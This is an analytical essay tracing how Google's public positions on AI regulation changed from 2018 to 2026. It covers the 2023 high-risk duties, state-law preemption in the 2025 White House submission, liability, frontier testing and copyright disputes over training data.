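# Google's 2025 submission to the US AI Action Plan and its earlier calls for AI regulation

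## What did Google ask for when it called for AI regulation?

Google, one of the world's largest AI developers, has long publicly advised governments on how to regulate the technology. In January 2020 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, wrote that AI was too important not to regulate. In March 2025 Google told the Trump administration that AI policymaking had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". That complaint appears in *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), a 12-page submission that also asked the White House to support overriding state laws on the most capable AI models, to protect training on publicly available copyrighted material and to rework export controls. The change in Google's position was smaller than it appears, because the company had originally wanted less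 regulation than Pichai's statement suggests.

Google filed the submission in response to two federal bodies, which had asked the public what to include in an AI Action Plan, the national AI strategy that President Trump had ordered in January 2025. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) gives March 15 as the deadline and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Google's main rivals, also filed. The administration published the plan that July. Google wanted federal preemption of state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override state law on the same subject. Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without permission. Export controls are government limits on supplying sensitive technology, such as AI chips, abroad.

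### The Financial Times article

In December 2018, thirteen months before the 2020 article, Pichai was still defending self-regulation. He told The Washington Post that worries about harmful uses of AI were "very legitimate", but added, "I do think companies should self-regulate", according to *Google chief trusts AI makers to regulate the technology* (2018), an Agence France-Presse report in Manila Bulletin. He pointed to Google's AI principles, an internal code from June 2018 in which the company promised, among other things, not to design AI for weapons. By September 2019 he wanted governments to repurpose existing laws sector by sector, and warned against "rushing into it in a way that prevents innovation and research", according to Hamilton's *Google's CEO Sundar Pichai warns against 'rushing' into regulating AI* in Business Insider.

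Pichai (2020), in *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, kept the sector-by-sector idea but dropped the claim that companies could manage alone. He wrote in the Financial Times that companies could not build new technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used". His proposals for the law itself fill about three paragraphs. He wrote that governments could build on existing rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He thought a good framework would consider safety, explainability (whether people can find out how a system reached its result), fairness and accountability. It would also be proportionate, weighing potential harms, "especially in high-risk areas", against social opportunities.

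Google wanted regulation to give broad guidance that would be applied differently in each sector. It said the existing rules on medical devices were a good starting point for AI-assisted heart monitors, while governments would have to write new rules for self-driving vehicles. It also said the EU and the US should align their approaches, since global standards would not work otherwise.

Pichai gave a speech in Brussels on January 20, as the article was appearing. *'A.I. needs to be regulated'* (Drozdiak, 2020) reported that the EU was weeks away from publishing its own plans. An early draft included binding obligations for companies that develop AI for "high-risk sectors", such as healthcare and transport. Some regulation was coming to Europe regardless of Google's views, and Pichai was writing about what form it should take.

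His article gave legislators almost nothing to act on. He proposed no regulator, license, bill or penalty, and he named deepfakes and facial recognition as real concerns without suggesting a rule for either. His reference to the GDPR had some substance, since that law is binding and carries fines, but it governs only personal data, and AI systems can do harm in other ways. It was also an awkward law for Google to praise. ITPro's *Google CEO says it's time to regulate AI* pointed out that regulators had already fined the company for data protection breaches, and that it had outspent every other technology company on lobbying in 2018.

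Reviewers at the time were unkind. TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) took the call for regulation to be "a warning against it". On this reading Pichai wanted governments to regulate his competitors: Google made no money from deepfakes, and in facial recognition for governments Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir were ahead. The choice of examples does fit that theory. The self-driving cars do not. New rules there would fall on Waymo, Alphabet's own subsidiary, which was already running a commercial ride service in Phoenix, as 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* noted. (Waymo might of course have welcomed the legal certainty.)

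*Google's Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020), a Washington Post analysis carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said that technology companies had concluded regulation was coming and were working to shape it into something they could live with. Critics had criticized Pichai for a lack of specifics, but he was clear that one priority was avoiding a patchwork of differing laws around the world. This reading assumes no hidden motives, and it is the better of the two because the text of the article supports it. It also fits Google's 2025 use of the word "patchwork" to describe the laws of US states.

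### Duties for high-risk systems

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Pichai responded on the podcast Hard Fork that he saw no effective way to pause "without getting governments involved", according to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023). He also added the second half of the slogan, saying that AI was too important an area not to regulate and also "too important an area not to regulate well". In a 60 Minutes interview the same year, he repeated that the push to adopt AI needed good regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without Oversight*.

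Pichai used the two-part slogan again in the Financial Times on May 22, and called for the US and Europe to cooperate on future rules. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day. *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments to regulate AI* (Prakash, 2023) covers both. OpenAI wanted an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most advanced systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Prakash quotes nothing as specific from Pichai.

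Google had published its concrete recommendations three days earlier in *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from May 2023. It grouped them under opportunity, responsibility and security, and insisted that governments should not pursue any one of these at the expense of the others. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, introduced the white paper on Google's blog in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023). He repeated its rejection of a halt to AI development, arguing that a halt would be "unlikely to be successful or effective" and would leave those who stopped behind those who did not.

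In the white paper, Google argued for regulation partly on commercial grounds. It said that businesses and consumers who do not trust AI will hesitate to adopt it, and then nobody gets the benefits. It also warned that rules aimed at the highest-risk applications can deter work on the most valuable ones, and that transparency can reduce accuracy, security and privacy. Much of the paper covers what governments should fund or encourage, including research, shared computing resources, training and visas for experts. It also has short passages on copyright and trade controls.

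The regulatory core fits on one page. Google first wanted governments to make existing agencies issue detailed guidance on how their current powers, for example over discrimination or product safety, apply to AI. The agencies would also report regularly on where they lacked the capacity to oversee it. Then came duties for "high-risk AI systems", which the company defined as systems intended for applications that pose a material risk of significantly harming people or property, or of imperiling access to essential services. Governments should require the following for such systems:

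- documentation of the intended use, known inappropriate uses and known risks, with advice on managing them for the businesses and people who use the system
- a risk assessment by independent experts, who could be internal or external
- disclosure of the results of assessments, with protection for trade secrets and controlled technologies
- documentation, assessment and management practices in line with relevant standards as these develop
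- proportionate penalties for deployments that do not comply, with a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem given how new the technology is

This is the most explicit request for binding law that Google made in these years, but it has weaknesses. The independent experts may be the company's own staff, Google did not say who would receive the disclosures, and no one would have to approve a system before its release.

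The definition of "high-risk" matters more than any of these, because it depends on intended use. Software that a firm sells to hospitals for deciding which patients to treat first is plainly high-risk. A general chatbot, which its maker intends for no specific use, may not be, even if a clinic uses it for the same decision. The duties would then fall on whoever built the medical product, and the developer of the underlying model could avoid them.

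In the white paper's list of security research tasks, Google suggested that governments "consider thresholds (e.g., size, capability)" above which AI systems might present new risks and need additional oversight. This is the only regulatory proposal in the white paper that would cover a model because of its own properties, regardless of its intended use. Google did not give a figure or specify who would do the overseeing or what it would involve.

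Search Engine Journal's *Google Policy Agenda Reveals AI Regulation Wishlist* said that the agenda "largely ignores open source AI and focuses on limiting restraints on innovation". The first claim is fair, since the agenda mentions open-source systems only in a parenthesis about legal liability. The second ignores the agenda's page of duties, which are restraints in the ordinary sense.

### A hub without a "Department of AI"

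Google's next statement was about who should regulate AI. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI accountability. It wanted to know which measures, voluntary or regulatory, could give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe (NTIA, 2023). By June it had received more than 1,400 comments, about 175 of them from organizations.

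Google recommended what it called a hub-and-spoke model. The hub would be a central body of technical experts, for which Google proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The spokes would be the existing regulators of industries such as banking, medicine and transport. If a bank used AI to decide on loans, for example, the banking regulator would still enforce the lending laws, and NIST would advise the regulator on how to test the system for bias. Google preferred this to a "Department of A.I.", a phrase from its filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*.

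Google also said in its filing that disclosures should explain the "general logic and assumptions" behind an application, according to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's account of the comments. Google thought it good practice to tell people which inputs usually influence the result most and which ones the developer deliberately left out, such as gender or race. The company again warned of trade-offs, such as the one between transparency and security. Goodman also lists Google among the many commenters who considered a federal privacy law necessary or important for trustworthy AI. Such a law would be binding, but it would not be specifically about AI.

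Unlike Google, Microsoft endorsed a new regulator that would license foundation models, the broad models on which other companies build their products. The Washington Examiner grouped OpenAI with Microsoft, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress in May for an agency with the power to license. OpenAI was more tentative in its filing. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*, it suggested that registration and licensing might become necessary for future foundation models with significant risks. Goodman, however, cites the same filing as support for voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before release. Anthropic asked for mandatory adversarial testing before release, and for developers to report large training runs to regulators in advance. Of the four companies, Google seems to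 have asked for the least control over how models are made.

A licensing agency can refuse a license. Under the hub-and-spoke model, by contrast, each regulator deals with AI used in its own sector, and no one is responsible for deciding whether a powerful general model should be built or sold.

There are respectable arguments for Google's preference for sector rules over a single agency. Skeptics of a single agency told the Washington Examiner that it would have to treat a hospital and a transport company alike or spread itself too thin, and that licenses would favor incumbents and burden open-source developers. Google was an incumbent, so it was arguing against a licensing scheme that might have protected it. Sector rules also had support outside the industry. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Hamilton in 2019 that the approach made "a lot of sense" because risks differ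 with the context, although she thought some areas, such as facial recognition, might need new laws.

The weak point of Google's hub-and-spoke design is the hub, NIST, which cannot enforce anything, as the Washington Examiner observed, and would need new powers from Congress to set binding rules. Goodman also found a problem with the spokes, the sector regulators, because not all of them have the expertise to hold AI systems accountable. NTIA favored combining sector regulators with a stronger central capacity, which is close to Google's design. But it went further than Google on duties, recommending that high-risk systems in some circumstances face mandatory independent evaluation or certification, for some of them before release.

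### Seven principles and five bills

A year later, Google restated its position for Congress in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024). Walker opened with the same slogan and praised the US approach so far, which consisted of voluntary company commitments, a federal executive order with guidance for regulators, and a policy roadmap from a bipartisan group of senators. He again supported a hub-and-spoke model, with NIST as an example of a hub, and opposed a single AI regulator. The country has no "Department of Engines", he wrote, so it should make every agency an AI agency. He wanted legislators to find and fill gaps in existing law, arguing that whatever is illegal without AI is illegal with it. He also supported a way for websites to opt out of AI training, and national approaches in place of hundreds of state bills.

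He also asked regulators to focus on the outputs of AI systems rather than the underlying computer science. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024) objected that this could mean waiting for harm. The deep learning methods behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could also help someone design a poison, and by the time a dangerous output appears it may be too late. The group, which campaigned for stricter rules, supported the hub-and-spoke idea only if the hub had real regulatory authority, whereas NIST writes standards that companies can "follow or ignore as they please". The group also saw no sense in dividing oversight of one general-purpose model among 20 agencies when the same system can act as therapist, pharmacist and investment adviser. Of these objections to Google's design, this is the hardest to answer, and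 the seven principles don't address it.

Google backed specific legislation when Walker endorsed five bills from the Senate roadmap. PYMNTS's *AI Regulation* names two of them and describes the five as meant to advance standards, American leadership and innovation. The Future of AI Innovation Act would formally establish the US AI Safety Institute, according to SIIA, a software industry association. The AI Grand Challenges Act would set up prizes for AI research, according to Axios' *TechNet endorses seven AI bills* (2024). In a two-page brochure, apparently from around the same time, Google also backed the CREATE AI Act, which would authorize a national pool of research resources. Bills of this kind build institutions and spend money without setting requirements that developers must meet before releasing a model.

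Google's brochure, *An AI Opportunity Agenda for the United States*, also has a sentence that reads like an early version of its 2025 complaint. The company wrote that there had been "a strong focus on addressing potential risks from AI" and that there was now an urgent need to work on AI's promise.

Up to mid-2024, then, the new binding law Google had asked for consisted of rules for self-driving cars, a federal privacy law and the 2023 duties for high-risk systems. It was also open to filling gaps in existing law, though it mostly did not identify them. It never asked for licensing, a dedicated regulator or mandatory approval before a model's release. Of its requests, only the high-risk duties would have changed much for AI developers in general. The seven principles leave out those duties and the idea of size or capability thresholds. Omitting a proposal from a short blog post does not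 withdraw it, but Google had stopped putting forward its most demanding one seven months before Trump returned to office.

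## What did Google tell the White House about state laws and developers' duties?

Google dated its submission March 13, 2025. OpenAI filed its own the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025). NITRD, the federal research program that collected the comments with the White House, lists 10,068 responses.

Google's 12-page submission has three parts. The first, on investing in AI, covers energy, export controls, research funding and a "pro-innovation federal framework", and includes the request about state laws. The second is about getting federal agencies to buy and use more AI. The third is about what the United States should promote abroad, and contains most of Google's comments on liability, disclosure and testing. Some of these are plainly aimed at the EU, but the liability passage applies to any government that regulates high-risk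 AI, and Google is unlikely to have wanted the US government to promote these views abroad while doing the opposite at home. They can fairly be read as Google's general position, though it was not drafting a US statute.

### Which state laws would fall?

Google asked the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An executive order cannot preempt state law, as TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* pointed out, so Congress would have to pass a statute. Google did put the request under a heading about federal legislation.

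How many state laws would be preempted depends on how broadly "affect" is read. Google's executive summary uses a much narrower phrase, state laws "on frontier AI development". An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, shows that state AI legislation covers more than model development. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, dealt mainly with how companies develop models and would have required safety measures before training and before release. Utah instead requires generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they are synthetic. Colorado's legislation requires both developers of high-risk systems and deployers, the businesses that use systems built by others, to prevent discrimination.

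Google did not say whether it meant a federal law that would override only state rules on developing frontier models, or one that would override any state law affecting those models. The narrower version would block another bill like SB 1047 but leave the Utah and Colorado laws in place. The broader version might block those laws too, since a shop's chatbot in Utah or a hiring tool in Colorado may well run on Gemini, Google's main family of models. Google also did not say whether the federal law would override older state law, such as the law of negligence, when a court applies it to a frontier model.

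Google also wanted "a national approach to privacy". In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) took this to mean preempting state privacy laws as well. That seems right, although Google did not use the word "preempt" there.

Google gave one sentence to why states should stay out of regulating frontier models. It called this "properly a federal prerogative" and said that a unified framework could focus on national security while letting innovation thrive. OpenAI had argued more fully in its 2024 letter against SB 1047 that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they matter for national security and competitiveness.

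This argument has some merit. The federal government knows things about weapons that no state does. A developer also can't easily train a separate model for each state, so one large state with strict rules may in effect set them for the whole country. The law firm Covington & Burling wrote in *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024) that SB 1047 would likely have become a de facto national standard. But this is an argument for federal rules, and if Congress overrides the states' rules without writing its own, there will be none at either level. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, had no confidence that the federal government would act, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

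Google said very little about the framework that would replace state law, beyond giving it two purposes, security and innovation. It did not say what duties frontier developers would have, what the penalties would be or who would enforce them. Nor did it ask Congress to have federal rules ready before overriding state laws. Elsewhere in the document, it proposed voluntary evaluations and technical standards, which presumably would have made up most of the framework.

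OpenAI said more than Google about what the government would get in return. Its submission, signed by Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership run by the Commerce Department. Companies that took part would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities. In exchange, they would receive classified threat intelligence, an easier path to federal contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security", with SB 1047 as the example. Google's request for preemption was worded more broadly and had no conditions.

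Meyer observed that OpenAI wanted only the voluntary deal, whereas Google did not oppose federal regulation of specific applications. OpenAI also built its case around the Chinese Communist Party, while Google mentioned China in a passage about patents.

### The road from June 2024

Google had been moving toward preemption since at least June 2024, when Walker counted more than 600 AI bills in US states. He wanted lawmakers to step in "at points of actual harm" and asked for "truly national approaches, aligned with international standards wherever possible", but he did not ask Congress to override state laws. By March 2025, Lehane had counted 781 state bills for that year alone.

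The fight over SB 1047 came in between. The bill's restrictions covered only models that cost more than $100 million or needed more than a set amount of computing power to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could enable attacks on infrastructure, highly damaging cyberattacks or mass casualties, or help create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Covington & Burling, the bill would also have required annual third-party audits, a means of shutting models down and incident reporting.

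Google clearly opposed the bill. The Markup quotes Google's letter to lawmakers, which warned that the bill would make the state one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" in the world for developing and deploying AI. A Reuters article from the same month, *Explainer-Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, attributes a very similar line to Meta, so the exact wording of Google's letter is a little uncertain. Reuters also reported that Google had written to Wiener with concerns, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that trade groups representing Google and Meta lobbied against the bill.

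Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California AI bill in September 2024. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google among the opponents and quotes its statement thanking Newsom, which said the company looked forward to working with him and the federal government on "appropriate safeguards". Newsom's objection resembled arguments in Google's own papers. He said the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large model performed them.

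This is still awkward for Google, because in 2023 it asked governments to consider size or capability thresholds, and SB 1047 turned that idea into a bill. Google proposed no thresholds in its 2024 principles or in the submission, which weakens any reply that it had wanted federal or better ones.

### What developers would owe

Google still favored regulating AI applications sector by sector, but it made it harder for regulators to act. It said they should build on existing rules and intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". Whether to regulate at all would depend on context, because autocorrect does not pose the same risks as software in an emergency room. In 2023, Google had already called for laws requiring documentation and risk assessments for high-risk systems. Now a regulator would first have to show the need. Google did not say what evidence would be enough, and for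 rare but severe harms, the evidence may come only after the harm has occurred.

Google also gave technical standards a different role. In its 2023 white paper, it wanted companies to use international standards, such as the ISO 42001 series on managing AI, to show that they complied with the law. In 2025 it still wanted regulations to align with standards, but added that in many instances these "may be better than defining specific terms or thresholds in law or policy". It argued that standards keep pace with technology. Numbers written into a statute do date quickly, but a standard binds nobody until a law or a contract refers to it. Google still wanted the US and its allies to agree on "risk thresholds" for frontier models, but it didn't want legislators to set them.

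Google told the government to oppose disclosure mandates that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. It preferred model cards and technical reports, in which developers already describe their models voluntarily. In 2023, Google had asked for a legal duty to disclose the results of risk assessments, with an exception for trade secrets. In 2025 it no longer asked for that duty. It objected to "overly broad" mandates, so it did not rule out a narrow one, but it didn't describe what a narrow one would require.

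Google's position changed most on liability. In 2023 it asked governments only to "clarify" who might be liable when someone misuses an AI system, and named researchers, creators, implementers and end users as the candidates. In its 2025 submission, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should bear responsibility for that step. It said that the original developer often cannot see how a deployer uses its model, and that the deployer is often better placed to manage the risks. It then added, without qualification, that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

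Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* criticized the sentence on misuse. Platformer said Google would not want to be responsible if someone used a future Gemini to create a new pathogen, apparently because Google had not known of the plan. This is a little unfair to the control principle, which is sensible in ordinary cases, since a company that sells a general tool can't supervise every customer. But a developer does control how it trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and by Google's own principle it should answer for doing that badly. The sentence on misuse has no exception for misuse that a developer could foresee and prevent, so it conflicts with the control principle in the cases that worry people most.

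Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models. It had never asked for such checkpoints, but in this submission it explicitly opposed them.

### A patient in the emergency room

Suppose a hospital uses a Google model to decide which emergency patients to see first. The model ranks a man with a heart attack as low priority, and he suffers lasting damage while he waits.

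| | White paper, 2023 | Submission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital uses the system | The law requires documentation of uses and risks, and an assessment by independent experts, who may be in-house | No fixed duty; a health regulator may create one where it can demonstrate the need |
| Google | Owes these duties if it made the system for this purpose; probably not if it supplied only a general model | Gives the hospital the information it needs to comply with any rules, for example on training or human oversight |
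| The hospital | Gets advice on managing the risks; may face penalties if its deployment breaks the rules | Will often be the one to manage risks, monitor the system and keep logs |
| Liability for the harm | Open; governments should clarify it | Lies with whoever most controlled the step that failed, but not with the developer if the cause was misuse |

Under the submission, responsibility depends on why the model's ranking was wrong. If Google had documented that the model was unsuitable for chest pain and the hospital used it anyway, the hospital is responsible. If the fault came from training and no hospital could have found it, the control principle suggests that Google is responsible, so the company was not asking for general immunity.

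The main protection the patient loses between Google's 2023 and 2025 proposals is the compulsory assessment, which might have caught the problem before he arrived. Existing rules on medical devices and malpractice would apply under both proposals, because Google did not ask anyone to repeal them. But his lawsuit would normally rest on state law, and because the word "affect" is vague, Google's lawyers could at least try to argue that a broad preemption statute barred the claim. Google neither asked for that result nor ruled it out.

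### Tests for the most dangerous capabilities

The submission has more on frontier risks than coverage suggests. Google said it was "particularly valuable" for the US government to develop and maintain its own ability to evaluate frontier models where it has unique expertise, and named national security, cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google said the government should identify capabilities that could endanger national security and work with industry on safeguards. It suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST could create voluntary evaluations for major risks, write guidelines for scaling models up responsibly, research protections such as tamper-proofing and help a private evaluation industry grow. Google also wanted partnerships with the national laboratories on the same weapons risks.

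In March 2025, Google was asking for more government expertise at NIST while the agency was losing staff. Meyer noted that the administration's mass firings had hit NIST hard, and Axios described officials as knocking down or reshaping Biden-era policy focused on safety. Google also recommended keeping the existing restrictions and minimum risk practices for AI in national security work, which bind the government itself. For synthetic media, it backed voluntary watermarking standards but admitted that a motivated person can remove a watermark.

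Google's most original proposal was "home government" testing, which it also called "test once, run everywhere". A developer whose model has capabilities critical to national security would work with its own government on narrow, scientifically rigorous tests, and other countries would accept the result. For instance, the US government might test a new Gemini model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and Japan would then let Google sell the model there without testing it again.

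Few governments have the secret knowledge needed to judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, and showing dangerous capabilities to 30 governments creates risks. Repeating the tests would also take time. But a home government has an interest in its own companies' exports, and other countries would have to trust it. The evaluations Google wanted from NIST were voluntary, and Google did not say what should happen to a model that does badly. A government that accepted another's result would give up its own check in return for one that the developer might have been free to ignore at home.

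### Explaining the new tone

After complaining about "disproportionate attention to the risks", Google wrote that policymakers had often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do, but that this was "beginning to shift under the new Administration". It quoted Vice President JD Vance on catching "lightning in a bottle" and looked forward to a "golden era of opportunity". Less than nine months earlier, Walker had praised the US government's approach, including President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded soon after taking office. Google didn't say which policymakers it meant, but its complaint is hard to reconcile with Walker's praise.

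Platformer correctly reported that the word "safety" appears only once in Google's text, in a phrase about "safety benchmarks". The count is a misleading measure of the content because Google discussed the gravest risks as matters of national security. Platformer thought Anthropic had chosen that language to get the administration to listen, and Google may have done so for the same reason. In 2023 Google had also asked governments to invest in research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), but its 2025 section on research funding omits this request.

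The New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* credited the president, saying that companies changed course after he made AI dominance a priority. This is a convincing explanation of the tone, since the White House had asked how to avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and people who answer such a question tend to borrow its language. It explains much less of the substance. An article in the NZ Herald had already described an industry "about-face" on regulation during the fight over SB 1047, when Biden was still president. Before the election, Google had already opposed that bill, called for national approaches, and left the 2023 duties out of its principles.

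The growing number of state bills helps explain why Google asked for preemption when it did, although the counts include AI bills of every kind, not only those on frontier models. It doesn't explain why the company wanted so little federal regulation in their place, because a federal law containing the duties Google called for in 2023 would have ended the patchwork of state laws just as well.

International competition is the least supported explanation for the change. Google had already written of a "global competition for leadership" in AI in 2023, and Walker of a "global technology race" in 2024. The new development in early 2025 was the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model came close to American ones. OpenAI and Meta both used it to justify policies they already wanted, as Platformer pointed out, but Google did not make that argument.

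The best-supported explanation is that Google has long preferred light rules. In July 2023 it was already pressing the White House to do more to promote AI, according to MeriTalk. In all its papers, it favored sector rules and never called for approval before release. But a constant preference can't by itself explain why Google changed its mind about liability and about duties for high-risk systems. Most likely those duties were never central to what it wanted, and it stopped offering them once state legislators began to write binding rules for developers. Trump's return then let it ask the federal government outright for preemption.

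## Had Google changed its position on training data and export controls?

Google's position on training data hardly changed. It has defended free training on public web pages since at least 2023, and the only difference in the 2025 submission was that it left out Google's usual offer to let websites opt out. Its position on export controls changed more. In 2023 Google suggested new trade controls, but in 2025 it objected to an export control the government had just written.

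### Why training raises a copyright question

Developers copy enormous amounts of text to train language models. Copyright law normally reserves copying to the owner, so developers need either permission from a vast number of owners or a legal exception.

In the United States, whether a company may copy works to train a model depends on fair use. Courts apply it case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A developer can't be sure that its training was lawful until a court rules on it. In some other countries, the legislature has permitted copying for automated analysis in advance, sometimes on conditions, through text-and-data-mining exceptions. Either rule would settle only whether the training was lawful, so a chatbot that reproduces a newspaper article could still infringe the newspaper's copyright.

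Google made its legal argument at length in February 2025, in its response to a British government consultation on a new copyright exception. Google (2025) called training a "non-expressive" use, arguing that a model learns how pieces of words relate to each other across the whole training set and that nobody reads or enjoys the copied works in the process. It also said that "there are no copies of content in the model itself". That claim is too strong, because a model that can recite a text has kept it in some form. The following year, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google wrote that technical safeguards can help stop models from producing outputs that "reproduce works they were trained on".

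### The missing opt-out

In its 2023 white paper, Google asked governments for copyright systems that enable "appropriate and fair use" while giving publishers and creators "choice and control over reproduction of their works". That September it launched Google-Extended, which lets website owners keep their sites out of Gemini's training without losing their place in Google Search. Owners opt out by adding an entry to robots.txt, the file that lists which pages automated crawlers may visit.

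The US Copyright Office had just opened an inquiry into AI. Google responded that existing copyright principles were flexible enough, that courts should apply them to specific cases, and that premature legislation could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*. It also pointed to its new web controls, though these could affect only future models. In June 2024, Walker wrote more explicitly that website owners "should be able to use machine-readable tools to opt out".

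Google told the British government much the same in February 2025. It called a copyright exception without opt-outs the most competitive option but accepted one that let rights holders opt out. It also wanted a separate exception for commercial research, which would have added little if rights holders could opt out of that too.

Google did not mention opting out in its submission to the White House a few weeks later. It wrote that fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions allow training "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and avoid "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders", which are how publishers get paid.

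In the passage, Google defends existing copyright exceptions and doesn't ask for a new copyright law. It did want a federal privacy law to treat publicly available data differently from personal data, partly so that privacy rules would not hinder training. Google had already asked in the white paper for a legal framework for models' "incidental use" of personal information on the open web.

Google probably left the opt-out out of its 2025 submission because of the audience. The British government had proposed an opt-out, so Google had to take a position on it, whereas the White House had asked which requirements were burdening industry. Google had offered an opt-out, Google-Extended, since 2023, and the June 2026 paper mentioned opting out again. Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper* rightly described that paper as a collection of points Google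 had made before. In another post, *A practical approach to creative content and AI training*, Google added that developers should take reasonable steps not to circumvent opt-outs or paywalls.

Google made one real change to its position on training opt-outs between 2023 and 2026. The white paper included choice and control in the copyright system it recommended to governments. In 2026 Google described training on public web data as "legally protected" regardless, and the opt-out as something that "responsible model developers should give". On that view, an irresponsible developer in the United States could ignore a website's opt-out without infringing copyright. On its policy site, Google also prefers cross-industry standards for these controls to "top-down, fragmented regulations".

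### The argument over payment

Rights holders object that companies normally have to ask before copying a book, and an opt-out reverses this. The opt-out is also controlled by whoever runs the website, so a novelist can't edit the robots.txt file of a site that has posted her book without permission. AppleInsider's *Copyright laws shouldn't apply to AI training, proposes Google*, about a similar Google proposal in Australia, raised the further problem that outsiders may be unable to prove whether a company has stopped using the data.

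In the Copyright Office inquiry, the Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) declared "forceful opposition" to what it called technology companies' "flawed and inaccurate assertions". Google and its rivals base their legal case mainly on training being "transformative", meaning roughly that it puts a work to a new purpose. The Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents rights holders, argued that under the Supreme Court's decision in the Warhol case, a transformative purpose does not by itself decide whether a use is fair.

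Google has been firmer about payment than about opting out. It told the British government that "training on the open web must be free" and that a right to opt out does not entitle owners to payment. It argued that no single work matters to a model trained on billions of data points, so nobody can work out a sensible price for one, and that paying every owner would be prohibitively complex. This is a decent argument against paying any one owner much, but it only weakly supports paying all of them nothing, because Google also said that the value of the training data comes from the total collection.

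By June 2026, Google had deals to pay for specialized, non-public content and was testing partnerships with websites whose content keeps its AI answers up to date and accurate. It wants such deals to stay voluntary.

### What the courts had decided by late 2026

By October 2026, the main case over Google's own training had been running in a California federal court for three years, and the judge had yet to decide whether the authors and artists suing the company could do so on behalf of all similar owners. PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) covers a late attempt by seven textbook authors to join the case. Google called the attempt "too little, too late" and said that ownership, licensing and damages must be proved separately for each work. That is logically compatible with its claim to the British government that individual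 works hardly matter, but both claims make it harder for owners to get paid.

Other plaintiffs were at an earlier stage. *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* (Southern, 2026) reports that publishers alleged Google had trained Gemini on works they supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar. If that is true, an opt-out on the publishers' own websites would have been of little use. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reported that a judge had ruled that a group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, must sue Google and five other companies separately. Google did escape a publishers' case over its AI summaries, but that was an antitrust claim, despite the headline of AppleInsider's article, *Judge gives Google legal permission to steal content for AI summaries* (2026).

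The most important ruling involved Ross Intelligence, a startup that had developed an AI legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, which summarize points of law in court decisions. On September 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that copyright protects the headnotes and rejected Ross's fair use defense. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

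Opinions differ on how much this matters for Google. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning should concern companies being sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, read the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. If that reading is right, Google's own content deals could count against it.

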